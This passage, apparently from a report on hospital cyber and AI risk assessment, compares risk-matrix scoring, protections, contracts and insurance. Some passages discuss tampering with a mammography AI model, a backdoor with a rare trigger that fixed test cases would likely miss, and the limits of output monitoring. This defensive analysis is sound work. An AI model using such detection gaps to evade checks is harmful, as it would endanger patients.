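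9 × 1 × 10 = 90.

### Do different people give the same score?

Two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust analysed how staff use two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, and the teams' priority numbers differed markedly.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' work with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of these involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Hospitals don't record every incident, so the teams' frequency estimates may have been less wrong than this suggests.

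Health workers also disagree about how serious an event is. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, nurses graded the same written scenarios. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose "moderate harm" and 103 chose "sentinel event", the category for the most serious failures. They agreed more about surgery on the wrong part of the body, which 203 called a sentinel event.

Security specialists have similar difficulties with software flaws. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity score. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The design called for four flaws per person, so this probably means that 68% changed at least one of their four ratings. If so, a 25% chance of changing each rating would be enough to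 produce that result:

1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%.

Experienced analysts don't necessarily score risks more consistently. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo asked 44 analysts to rate six dangers in an airbag factory with four matrix methods. Agreement was below 0.6 in most cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This was true both between analysts and between the same analyst's ratings five months apart, and experts were no more consistent than beginners.

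Two studies from 2026 tested ratings of AI security:

- In Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, two assessors gave 30 scores each on a four-level scale. They agreed exactly on 60% of them and were within one level on 96.7%.
- In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters assessed threats to AI agents that make payments. Pairs of raters reached the same severity band 92% of the time.

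The second result shows that people can agree well when they have detailed instructions. The raters practised on two examples, then answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from those answers. On the scale that Carvalho and Melo used, agreement was about 0.8, although the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.52. The raters judged only severity, not how likely an attack was, which is the harder question for hospital AI.

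Even a disagreement of one point can matter. The example hospital's board gets regular reports on risks that score 10 or more. This table shows what happens to its register if one of the two ratings moves by a single point:

| Risk | Current score | Possible scores | Could cross the board's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few intensive care nurses | 16 | 12–20 | No |
| Ransomware | 12 | 8–16 | Yes |
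| Faulty update to the mammography reader | 12 | 8–16 | Yes |
| Upload to an unapproved AI tool | 10 | 5–15 | Yes |
| Theft from the note-drafting supplier | 9 | 6–12 | Yes |
| Late building project | 6 | 3–9 | No |
| Tampering with the mammography reader | 5 | 4–10 | Yes |

For five of the seven risks, one person's choice between neighbouring ratings could decide whether the board gets a regular report.

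Hospitals rarely keep records that would show such disagreements. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists first scored each failure separately. The team then discussed the differences and kept only the agreed scores, so a manager reading the final list couldn't tell where the physicists had disagreed.

Comparing scores between hospitals is harder still. *A Review of Risk Matrices Used in Acute Hospitals in England* (Kaya, Ward and Clarkson, 2019) found a large variety of matrices, some with designs that made misranking more likely, and often too little guidance on using them. Radiotherapy departments have the same problem with failure mode analysis. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collected hundreds of priority numbers but warns against using them for any analysis, because the departments had used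 different scales and methods.

### Attackers respond to defences

Past frequencies of cyberattacks can mislead even when the counts are accurate, because attackers, unlike storms, can respond to a hospital's defenses. If one way in is blocked, they may try another.

Suppose that the example hospital has a 3% annual chance of a break-in through staff logins and a 1% chance of one through a supplier's connection. It adds a second login check, which cuts the first figure to 0.5%. Its register now shows a total of about 1.5% instead of 4%. But suppose that the criminals it has blocked try the supplier's connection instead, and half of them succeed:

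0.5% + 1% + (2.5% × 0.5) = 2.75%.

The login check still helped, but only half as much as the register suggests.

Attackers could also adapt in ways that make rare attacks more common. As hospitals get better at stopping phishing, tampering may become more attractive, though most criminals would still struggle to profit from it.

Huang and colleagues use evidence such as configuration files and security scans to rate how feasible each kind of attack is, rather than relying on past frequencies. When they assumed stronger protections for five open-source AI projects, the overall ratings fell, from 324 to 266 in one project. But the rating for the most dangerous attack stayed the same, because the improvements didn't cover the controls needed to stop it. An attacker who could choose freely would presumably pick that attack. The method doesn't predict this choice, since it leaves out how often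 attackers try, what they gain and how they adapt.

### Hidden tampering leaves no record

Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) presents a system for weather warnings that combines a risk matrix with a consistent way to evaluate the results. A hospital can't do much to check its cyberattack scores this way, because even attacks that everyone notices are too rare at any one hospital to provide enough data.

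Suppose that the example hospital goes ten years without a disruptive attack. The chance of this is:

- 0.99¹⁰ = 90% if the true annual risk is 1%
- 0.92¹⁰ = 43% if the true annual risk is 8%

Ten years without an incident are therefore quite possible under either estimate. Hospitals can pool their records to estimate the risk of ransomware better, but pooling doesn't help much with tampering that nobody recognises.

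The lack of records can also make scores move in the wrong direction. Suppose the hospital starts checking its mammography reader's model file every week and finds that someone has altered it. Staff would probably raise the likelihood from 1 to at least 3, which would raise the score from 5 to at least 15, while a hospital that never checked would keep its score of 5. Yet the weekly checks have made patients safer, because the same alteration could previously have lasted a year.

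### Several systems, one supplier

A register normally scores each system separately, which can hide the danger of losing several at once. Suppose that the example hospital replaces its three AI systems with cloud versions. Each has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a year, and each outage costs $1 million. The table compares three independent suppliers with three products that all depend on one company's servers:

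| | Independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one outage | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% | 2% |
| Chance that all three fail in the same year | 0.02³ = 0.0008% | 2% |
| Average loss per year | $60,000 | $60,000 |

When three systems share a supplier instead of having independent ones, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing all three rises from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 50. The failures also happen on the same day, rather than possibly months apart.

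Real systems usually fall between these extremes. If half of each product's 2% risk comes from the shared company and half from its own faults, the chance of losing all three is still about 1%.

The matrix misses this. A 2% chance rates 3 for likelihood on the Lincolnshire scale, and the hospital might rate the loss of one tool 2 for impact because staff can cover for it. Each entry then scores 6, and none reaches the board. But the same staff may not be able to check patients for sepsis, type every note and read extra mammograms at once. If losing all three rates 4 for impact, a single entry for the shared supplier scores:

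3 × 4 = 12.

Money-based models can have the same flaw. If a simulation treats outages as independent, it will almost never produce a year in which all three systems fail.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's May guide covers this danger, with sections on dependence on a few suppliers and on failures that spread from one system to another. But its 15-point total still rates each system separately.

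### The case for risk matrices

Defenders of risk matrices accept many of these criticisms. Julian Talbot (2018) agrees that matrices can produce misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, but argues that they prompt discussion, keep workshops on track and present information concisely. In a further reply, he stresses that even Cox recommended only caution in using matrices.

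The argument about discussion is a good one, but it supports holding the meeting more than trusting the number. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, who had found serious faults in the scores, still valued the part where staff from different professions map out how care works (*Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, 2012). A radiologist, a nurse and a network engineer might discover that nobody checks whether the mammography reader's model has changed, even if they can't agree on a likelihood.

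Matrices are also cheap, since a small group can rate a risk in minutes. This makes them reasonable for a first sort of a long list. It is a much weaker defence of failure mode analysis. Dean Franklin and colleagues found that published hospital examples averaged eight people at eight meetings of an hour and a half:

8 × 8 × 1.5 = 96 hours of staff time.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, suggests that people stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and instead map out possible accidents and check the most important safeguards.

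Another defence of risk matrices is that the alternatives need data nobody has. *QuantTM* (2024) acknowledges that professionals may prefer subjective estimates of probability for this reason. The lack of data is a fair objection to a precise figure, such as a $5,000 annual loss from tampering. But a matrix also requires a guess, because scoring a threat's likelihood as 1 means estimating that its chance is below 0.1%.

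A matrix is also less useful for deciding how much to spend. ISACA's *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room* gives the example of spending $1 million to turn a red risk yellow. The colours don't show whether the improvement is worth the cost. A loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given amount, is more helpful if the hospital has reasonable estimates.

The most convincing answer to the critics is to show a range with a short scenario. For tampering, the example hospital could replace its single score of 5 with a range of 5 to 15, without new data or a complicated model. The board would then see that the risk might be well above its threshold.

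A hospital could also ask more people to score each risk. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked the same items very differently, but combining their rankings gave more consistent results. Consistent scores can still be wrong, especially for tampering, because the experts all lack the same evidence.

### Does any method improve decisions?

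There is little evidence that scoring risks leads to better decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that hardly any research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. Hospitals still use them heavily. In *Evaluation of the formal risk assessment practice in hospitals in England*, Kaya, Ward and colleagues (2021) studied the policies of 100 NHS hospitals and found that matrices were central to their risk assessments.

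Card, Ward and Clarkson report in *Trust-level risk evaluation and risk control guidance* that risk assessment tools have helped health organisations identify hazards but haven't measurably improved patient safety. They suggest that one reason is a lack of help with deciding what to do about the risks they identify. They found almost no useful guidance on this in NHS trusts in the east of England. If that is the main obstacle, more accurate scores alone would do little to improve safety.

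The strongest experiments tested whether people understand matrices. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online studies in which 2,699 people compared imaginary flood risks. A matrix wasn't always better than a short paragraph of text. People understood matrices better when the labels matched the real differences between the bands. For instance, if each band represented five times the chance of the previous one, the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 worked better than 1 to 5. But changing the design didn't affect whether people preferred to reduce a risk's likelihood or its impact.

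Money-based methods avoid some of the matrix's arithmetic errors, but that doesn't prove they lead to better decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends them wherever possible. The paper came from a team that was developing one such method, RISKEE, and planned to release it once they had enough evidence that it was correct. The paper also lists problems that numerical methods still face, including missing inputs, experts who disagree and feedback that arrives too late to be useful.

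Testing scoring methods on real cyberattacks would be extremely difficult. Suppose a better method halved a hospital's annual chance of a disruptive attack, from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in a one-year trial, researchers would need about 4,700 hospitals using the new method and 4,700 using the old one. The United States has only about 6,000 hospitals. Researchers could more easily give hospital managers invented risks with known probabilities and losses, and see which method leads them to spend a fixed budget best.

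## Which protections lower the score?

A protection can make an attack less likely, reduce the harm it does, or help staff notice it sooner. A risk matrix includes only likelihood and impact, so faster detection may not change the score. The best evidence is for ordinary IT security, while most protections designed for AI are supported by expert advice.

| Protection | What it mainly changes | Best evidence |
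|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Likelihood | Account records and insurance claims |
| Prompt updates and fewer exposed systems | Likelihood | Insurance claims |
| Network separation | Likelihood | Mostly expert advice |
| Limited permissions for AI agents | Likelihood | Experiments |
| Offline backups | Impact | Surveys of victims |
| Rehearsed manual work and an off switch | Impact | Mostly expert advice |
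| Signed models, test cases and output monitoring | Detection | Mostly expert advice |

### Making attacks less likely

Multi-factor login (a password plus a second check) protects individual accounts very well. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often attackers got into Microsoft business accounts over five months in 2022. They got into about 1% of accounts without this protection and 0.008% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%. Even when attackers had the password, the second check stopped 98.6% of attempts. Codes sent by text message failed more often than phone apps (1.7% against 1.0%). The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login system.

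The benefit to a whole organisation seems to be much smaller. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes how the broker Marsh compared eleven protections with insurance claims. Multi-factor login came last:

| Protection | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (closing unused connections and switching off unneeded services) | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
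| Monitoring of staff computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

One likely reason is that organisations miss some accounts. Suppose that the example hospital has 2,000 accounts and that Meyer's rates apply. The chance that attackers get into at least one account in five months is:

- all 2,000 accounts protected: 1 − 0.999921²⁰⁰⁰ = about 15%
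- 100 accounts missed: 1 − (0.999921¹⁹⁰⁰ × 0.989929¹⁰⁰) = about 69%.

Marsh's figures are correlations, and an organisation that hardens its systems probably does other things well too. A hospital therefore can't multiply the figures to predict its own risk.

The review found that hardening systems and installing updates promptly were consistently the two most effective protections. In one insurer's data, customers with a single unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

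Hospitals can start by protecting the systems that let staff log in remotely. Attackers got in through these systems in 87% of the ransomware claims in At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), and none of the claims began with an email. At-Bay is an insurer, and its data covers its own customers in all industries. Email was a more common cause in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025), a survey of 292 healthcare organisations. Victims blamed software flaws for 33% of attacks, malicious emails for 22% and stolen passwords for 18%.

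In *5 keys to governing the convergence of AI, cybersecurity and clinical risk*, Alabdulkarim warns that automatic updates can take down health record or radiology systems if nobody has tested them in a clinical setting. According to the review, attackers ever use about 5% of known flaws, so a hospital can install the fixes for those quickly and test the rest at a normal pace.

Network separation limits which computers can reach each other. The example hospital could let the mammography reader communicate only with the PACS and the supplier's update service. An intruder on a ward computer would then have to get past another barrier to reach the model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends separation but gives no data on its effect. The closest evidence in the review is that large companies with more open network connections had more signs of intrusion.

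The Council recommends giving AI agents only the permissions they need. An agent that drafts notes shouldn't have a password that lets it order drugs, and a person should approve any order, message to a patient or change to the record. Kearns' experiments, described earlier, support limiting each agent's access, although doing so did little to prevent false diagnoses.

### Limiting the harm

A backup helps only if the attackers can't reach it. Sophos (2024) found that criminals had tried to damage the backups of 95% of the healthcare organisations hit by ransomware. About two-thirds of these attempts succeeded, according to the full report, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2024* (2024):

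| | Backups damaged | Backups safe |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the ransom | 63% | 27% |
| Median cost of recovery | $750,000 | $375,000 |

A backup kept offline is much harder to damage. Organisations that protect their backups well are probably better prepared in general, which may explain some of the difference in the table.

One study in the review found that organisations with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than those without, but those that could recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those that couldn't. Sophos reports that the share of healthcare victims using backups to recover fell from 72% in an earlier survey to 51% in 2025. Across all industries, the share rose from 54% to 66% in 2026, according to SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026).

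For AI, the backup should include the model file, its settings and its connections to other systems. The Council also recommends keeping every version of each model the hospital has used, along with any standing instructions given to a language model. Staff can then go back to the previous version if an update goes wrong, and investigators can work out what the AI was doing on a particular day.

Backups can't undo data theft. Attacks in which criminals steal data without locking anything have tripled since 2023 and now make up 12% of healthcare ransomware cases, according to Digital Health Insights.

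Rehearsing manual work should reduce harm while the AI is off. The Council wants hospitals to test each fallback at least once a year and to work out the effect of losing the AI for an hour, a day, three days and a week. The AHA argues that clinical teams should do this planning, because IT staff can't decide how to diagnose a stroke without the PACS. No study in the review measured the effect on patients. The nearest evidence is IBM's finding that having and testing a response plan was among the factors linked to the largest savings in breach costs.

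Hospitals also need a safe way to switch the AI off. When the sepsis alert is off, a nurse may not realise it. The screen should remove the old scores and show a clear warning, and the wards should start manual checks at the same moment. An AI agent is harder to stop because it may be halfway through a task. The Council recommends a switch that can interrupt the agent and hold its unfinished actions for a person to review. An attacker could misuse such a switch, so the Council would require more than one person to authorise its use.

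### Noticing changes sooner

If the supplier digitally signs its model files, the hospital can check the signature before loading a file and every week afterwards. The check catches only changes made after signing.

Fixed test cases check the model's behaviour. Suppose that someone has altered the mammography reader so that it gives low scores to one cancer in ten. If staff run it on 50 old X-rays with confirmed cancers, the chance that at least one score changes is:

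1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%.

Between updates, the scores should match the saved ones, so even one unexplained change is a warning. After an update, some scores will change for good reasons, and staff have to judge whether the new version is worse. The Council suggests adding recent cases and, for riskier systems, running the new version in the background before anyone relies on it. These checks would probably still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

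Monitoring the AI's everyday output is better at finding large failures. The Council's example is a sepsis model that used to catch 85% of cases and now catches 60%. Small changes are much harder to see. The example hospital's 12,000 mammograms a year include about 6 cancers a month, so the altered reader would give a low score to:

6 × 0.1 = 0.6 extra cancers a month.

Nobody could distinguish that from chance. For the mammography reader, the weekly test is therefore far more useful than monthly statistics.

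### Is AI safer on the premises?

The argument for running AI on a hospital's own computers is that suppliers lose a lot of data. The American Hospital Association (AHA) says more than 80% of stolen patient records came from suppliers, insurers and other organisations outside hospitals. But this figure counts records rather than break-ins, and the attack on Change Healthcare probably accounts for much of it.

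A large cloud supplier may look after its servers better than a hospital can. The best evidence for this concerns email. The review cites an insurer's finding that large businesses running their own Microsoft email servers were 260% more likely to make a claim. Another insurer found claim rates of 0.19% for these servers, 0.14% for Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for Google's. The difference could be smaller for AI because AI servers, unlike email servers, usually aren't exposed to the internet. However, IBM found that breaches cost more at organisations moving to the cloud.

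The example hospital can reasonably keep its mammography reader on site if it has staff to install updates within days and watch the server at night. A hospital without such staff might be safer with a cloud version, although a breach at the supplier could then expose its X-rays.

### Does clinician review count as a protection?

Many risk assessments assume that a doctor will catch the AI's mistakes. The description of a Medium system in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's April guide, for example, relies on people reviewing every output. But in the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong AI suggestions easily misled radiologists.

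The example hospital could make the review more independent by asking radiologists to record their own opinion before they see the reader's marks. This would take longer, but a false score could no longer influence their first reading. Review does not protect against data theft, and it offers little protection when a sepsis alert never appears.

A hospital could test its reviewers before lowering the risk score because of their review. In a training session, radiologists could read old X-rays with some deliberately false AI scores. If they caught only half of the errors, the hospital shouldn't score the risk as though they caught them all. It also shouldn't count the review twice, once when it rates the harm and again when it lists protections.

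### What can a contract change?

The Council's guides suggest terms that hospitals can negotiate with AI suppliers:

- **Component list.** The supplier names the underlying model, software toolkits, hosting company and subcontractors, so the hospital can check whether a newly published flaw affects it.
- **Notice of changes.** The supplier gives, for example, 30 days' warning of an ordinary update and 72 hours' warning of a security fix.
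- **Control over updates.** The hospital can delay or reject an update, or return to the old version.
- **Limits on training.** The supplier can't train its models on patient data without written consent.
- **Notice of incidents.** The supplier reports security incidents within a set time, such as 24 to 48 hours.

There is no evidence of how much these contract terms reduce attacks. A component list doesn't fix a flaw. A ban on training removes one reason for a note-drafting supplier to keep recordings for years, but it doesn't protect the recordings the supplier needs for its daily work. The right to delay updates can increase risk if a hospital uses it to put off security fixes, so the contract should separate those fixes from changes to the model.

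### Insurance

Insurance can pay for much of the financial damage. The broker Willis analysed 5,500 cyber claims and concluded that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of the average data breach loss, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). The insurer Coalition (2026) says that 64% of its closed claims left the customer with nothing to pay. Both companies sell cyber insurance, and averages don't show the worst cases. At-Bay's largest payment for lost business reached the customer's $5 million limit, and the true loss was probably much higher. If the example hospital had the same limit, an attack costing $12 million would leave it with $7 million to pay.

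AI may create further gaps in insurance cover. The Council advises hospitals to check whether their cyber policy covers poisoned data or an altered model, whether their malpractice policy covers decisions made with AI, and whether they must tell the insurer which AI they use.

On a matrix that rates financial loss and patient harm separately, insurance can lower an attack's financial rating but not its rating for patient harm. If the hospital uses the higher of the two, the overall score may not change.

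### New scores for the example hospital

The example hospital plans to extend multi-factor login to every account, fix serious flaws within a week, keep offline copies of its AI systems and rehearse sepsis checks on paper. For the mammography reader, it will check the model's signature and run 50 test cases every week. The new ratings are illustrative:

| Rating | Now | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
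| Ransomware: likelihood | 3 | 3 | The annual chance might fall from 2% to 1%, which is still in the 1–10% band |
| Ransomware: impact | 4 | 3 | Staff can restore the main systems within a day and know how to work without them |
| **Ransomware: score** | **12** | **9** | |
| Tampering: likelihood | 1 | 1 | The scale has no lower rating |
| Tampering: impact | 5 | 5 | One missed cancer can still kill |
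| **Tampering: score** | **5** | **5** | |
| Tampering: detectability | 9 | 4 | Weekly checks would find most changes made inside the hospital |
| **Tampering: risk priority number** | **81** | **36** | 9 × 1 × 4 |

The ransomware score falls below 10 only because the impact rating drops from 4 to 3, and the board would then no longer get regular reports on it. The studies described earlier give some support for the lower rating, since they suggest that shorter and less severe attacks cause fewer deaths. But the hospital should keep the rating at 4, and the score at 12, until a drill has shown that staff can restore the systems in a day.

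The matrix score for tampering stays the same, even though finding the change within a week would prevent most of the missed cancers. A manager who saw only the matrix might conclude that the weekly checks were a waste of money. The score is a little less uncertain, though, because fewer people can now reach the model. The hospital might narrow the plausible likelihood from 1–3 to 1–2, which would narrow the range of scores from 5–15 to 5–10.

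### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurement that warns of a growing risk before any harm occurs. Each one has a threshold, and crossing it triggers an action. These four are illustrations for the example hospital:

| Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts without multi-factor login | More than 0 that work from outside the hospital, or 20 in total | Block outside access the same day |
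| Age of the oldest unfixed serious flaw on an internet-facing system | 7 days | Chief information officer approves a fix or disconnects the system |
| Time needed to restore the sepsis alert in the latest drill | 24 hours, or no drill for 6 months | Return the ransomware impact rating to 4 |
| Unexplained score changes in the mammography reader's weekly test | 1 change, or 1 missed test | Stop using the reader until staff find the cause |

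The seven-day limit has some support, because Marsh found fewer claims at organisations that fixed serious flaws within a week. The other thresholds are judgements. The Council's board report includes other measures hospitals could use, such as the number of overdue supplier checks.

An indicator is reliable only if the count behind it is accurate. For example, a forgotten account won't appear in the first row unless someone compares the list of accounts with the login system's records.

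### Cost and small hospitals

The planned protections may not pay for themselves. If they halved both the annual chance of a ransomware attack and its cost, the example hospital's expected loss would fall from $240,000 a year to:

0.01 × $6 million = $60,000 a year.

A programme costing $400,000 a year would therefore save only $180,000 in expected losses. The hospital might still choose it to protect patients or to avoid a loss it couldn't survive, but it would need to make that argument openly.

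Small hospitals have less money and fewer specialists, and attackers don't necessarily ignore them. Ransomware groups often scan the internet for vulnerable equipment and attack whatever they find. Among At-Bay's smallest customers, with revenue under $25 million, the average ransomware claim rose 40% in 2025 to $422,000.

The most effective protections in the review are mainly routine maintenance, which helps hospitals that can't afford expensive products. The review cites an Israeli survey in which six simple measures, including strong passwords, updates and multi-factor login, were associated with a fall in the share of organisations attacked from 80% to 42%. The organisations reported their own protections and attacks.

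Round-the-clock monitoring is harder for a small hospital to provide. Akira, the ransomware group behind the most At-Bay claims in 2025, launched two-thirds of its attacks at night or on weekends. The only victims that avoided full encryption had outside specialists watching their systems at all hours. At-Bay sells this service, so it has an interest in promoting it, but the timing of the attacks is a good reason to consider it.

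The Council lets hospitals with fewer than 200 beds assign their AI work to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator. Its list of minimum measures for these hospitals includes an inventory of AI systems, basic questions for suppliers, staff training and an off switch. Testing updates appears only on the list for medium-sized hospitals, although the guide elsewhere recommends testing after every major update. A small hospital could still save 50 old cases and run them through the system after each major update, which might take an afternoon.
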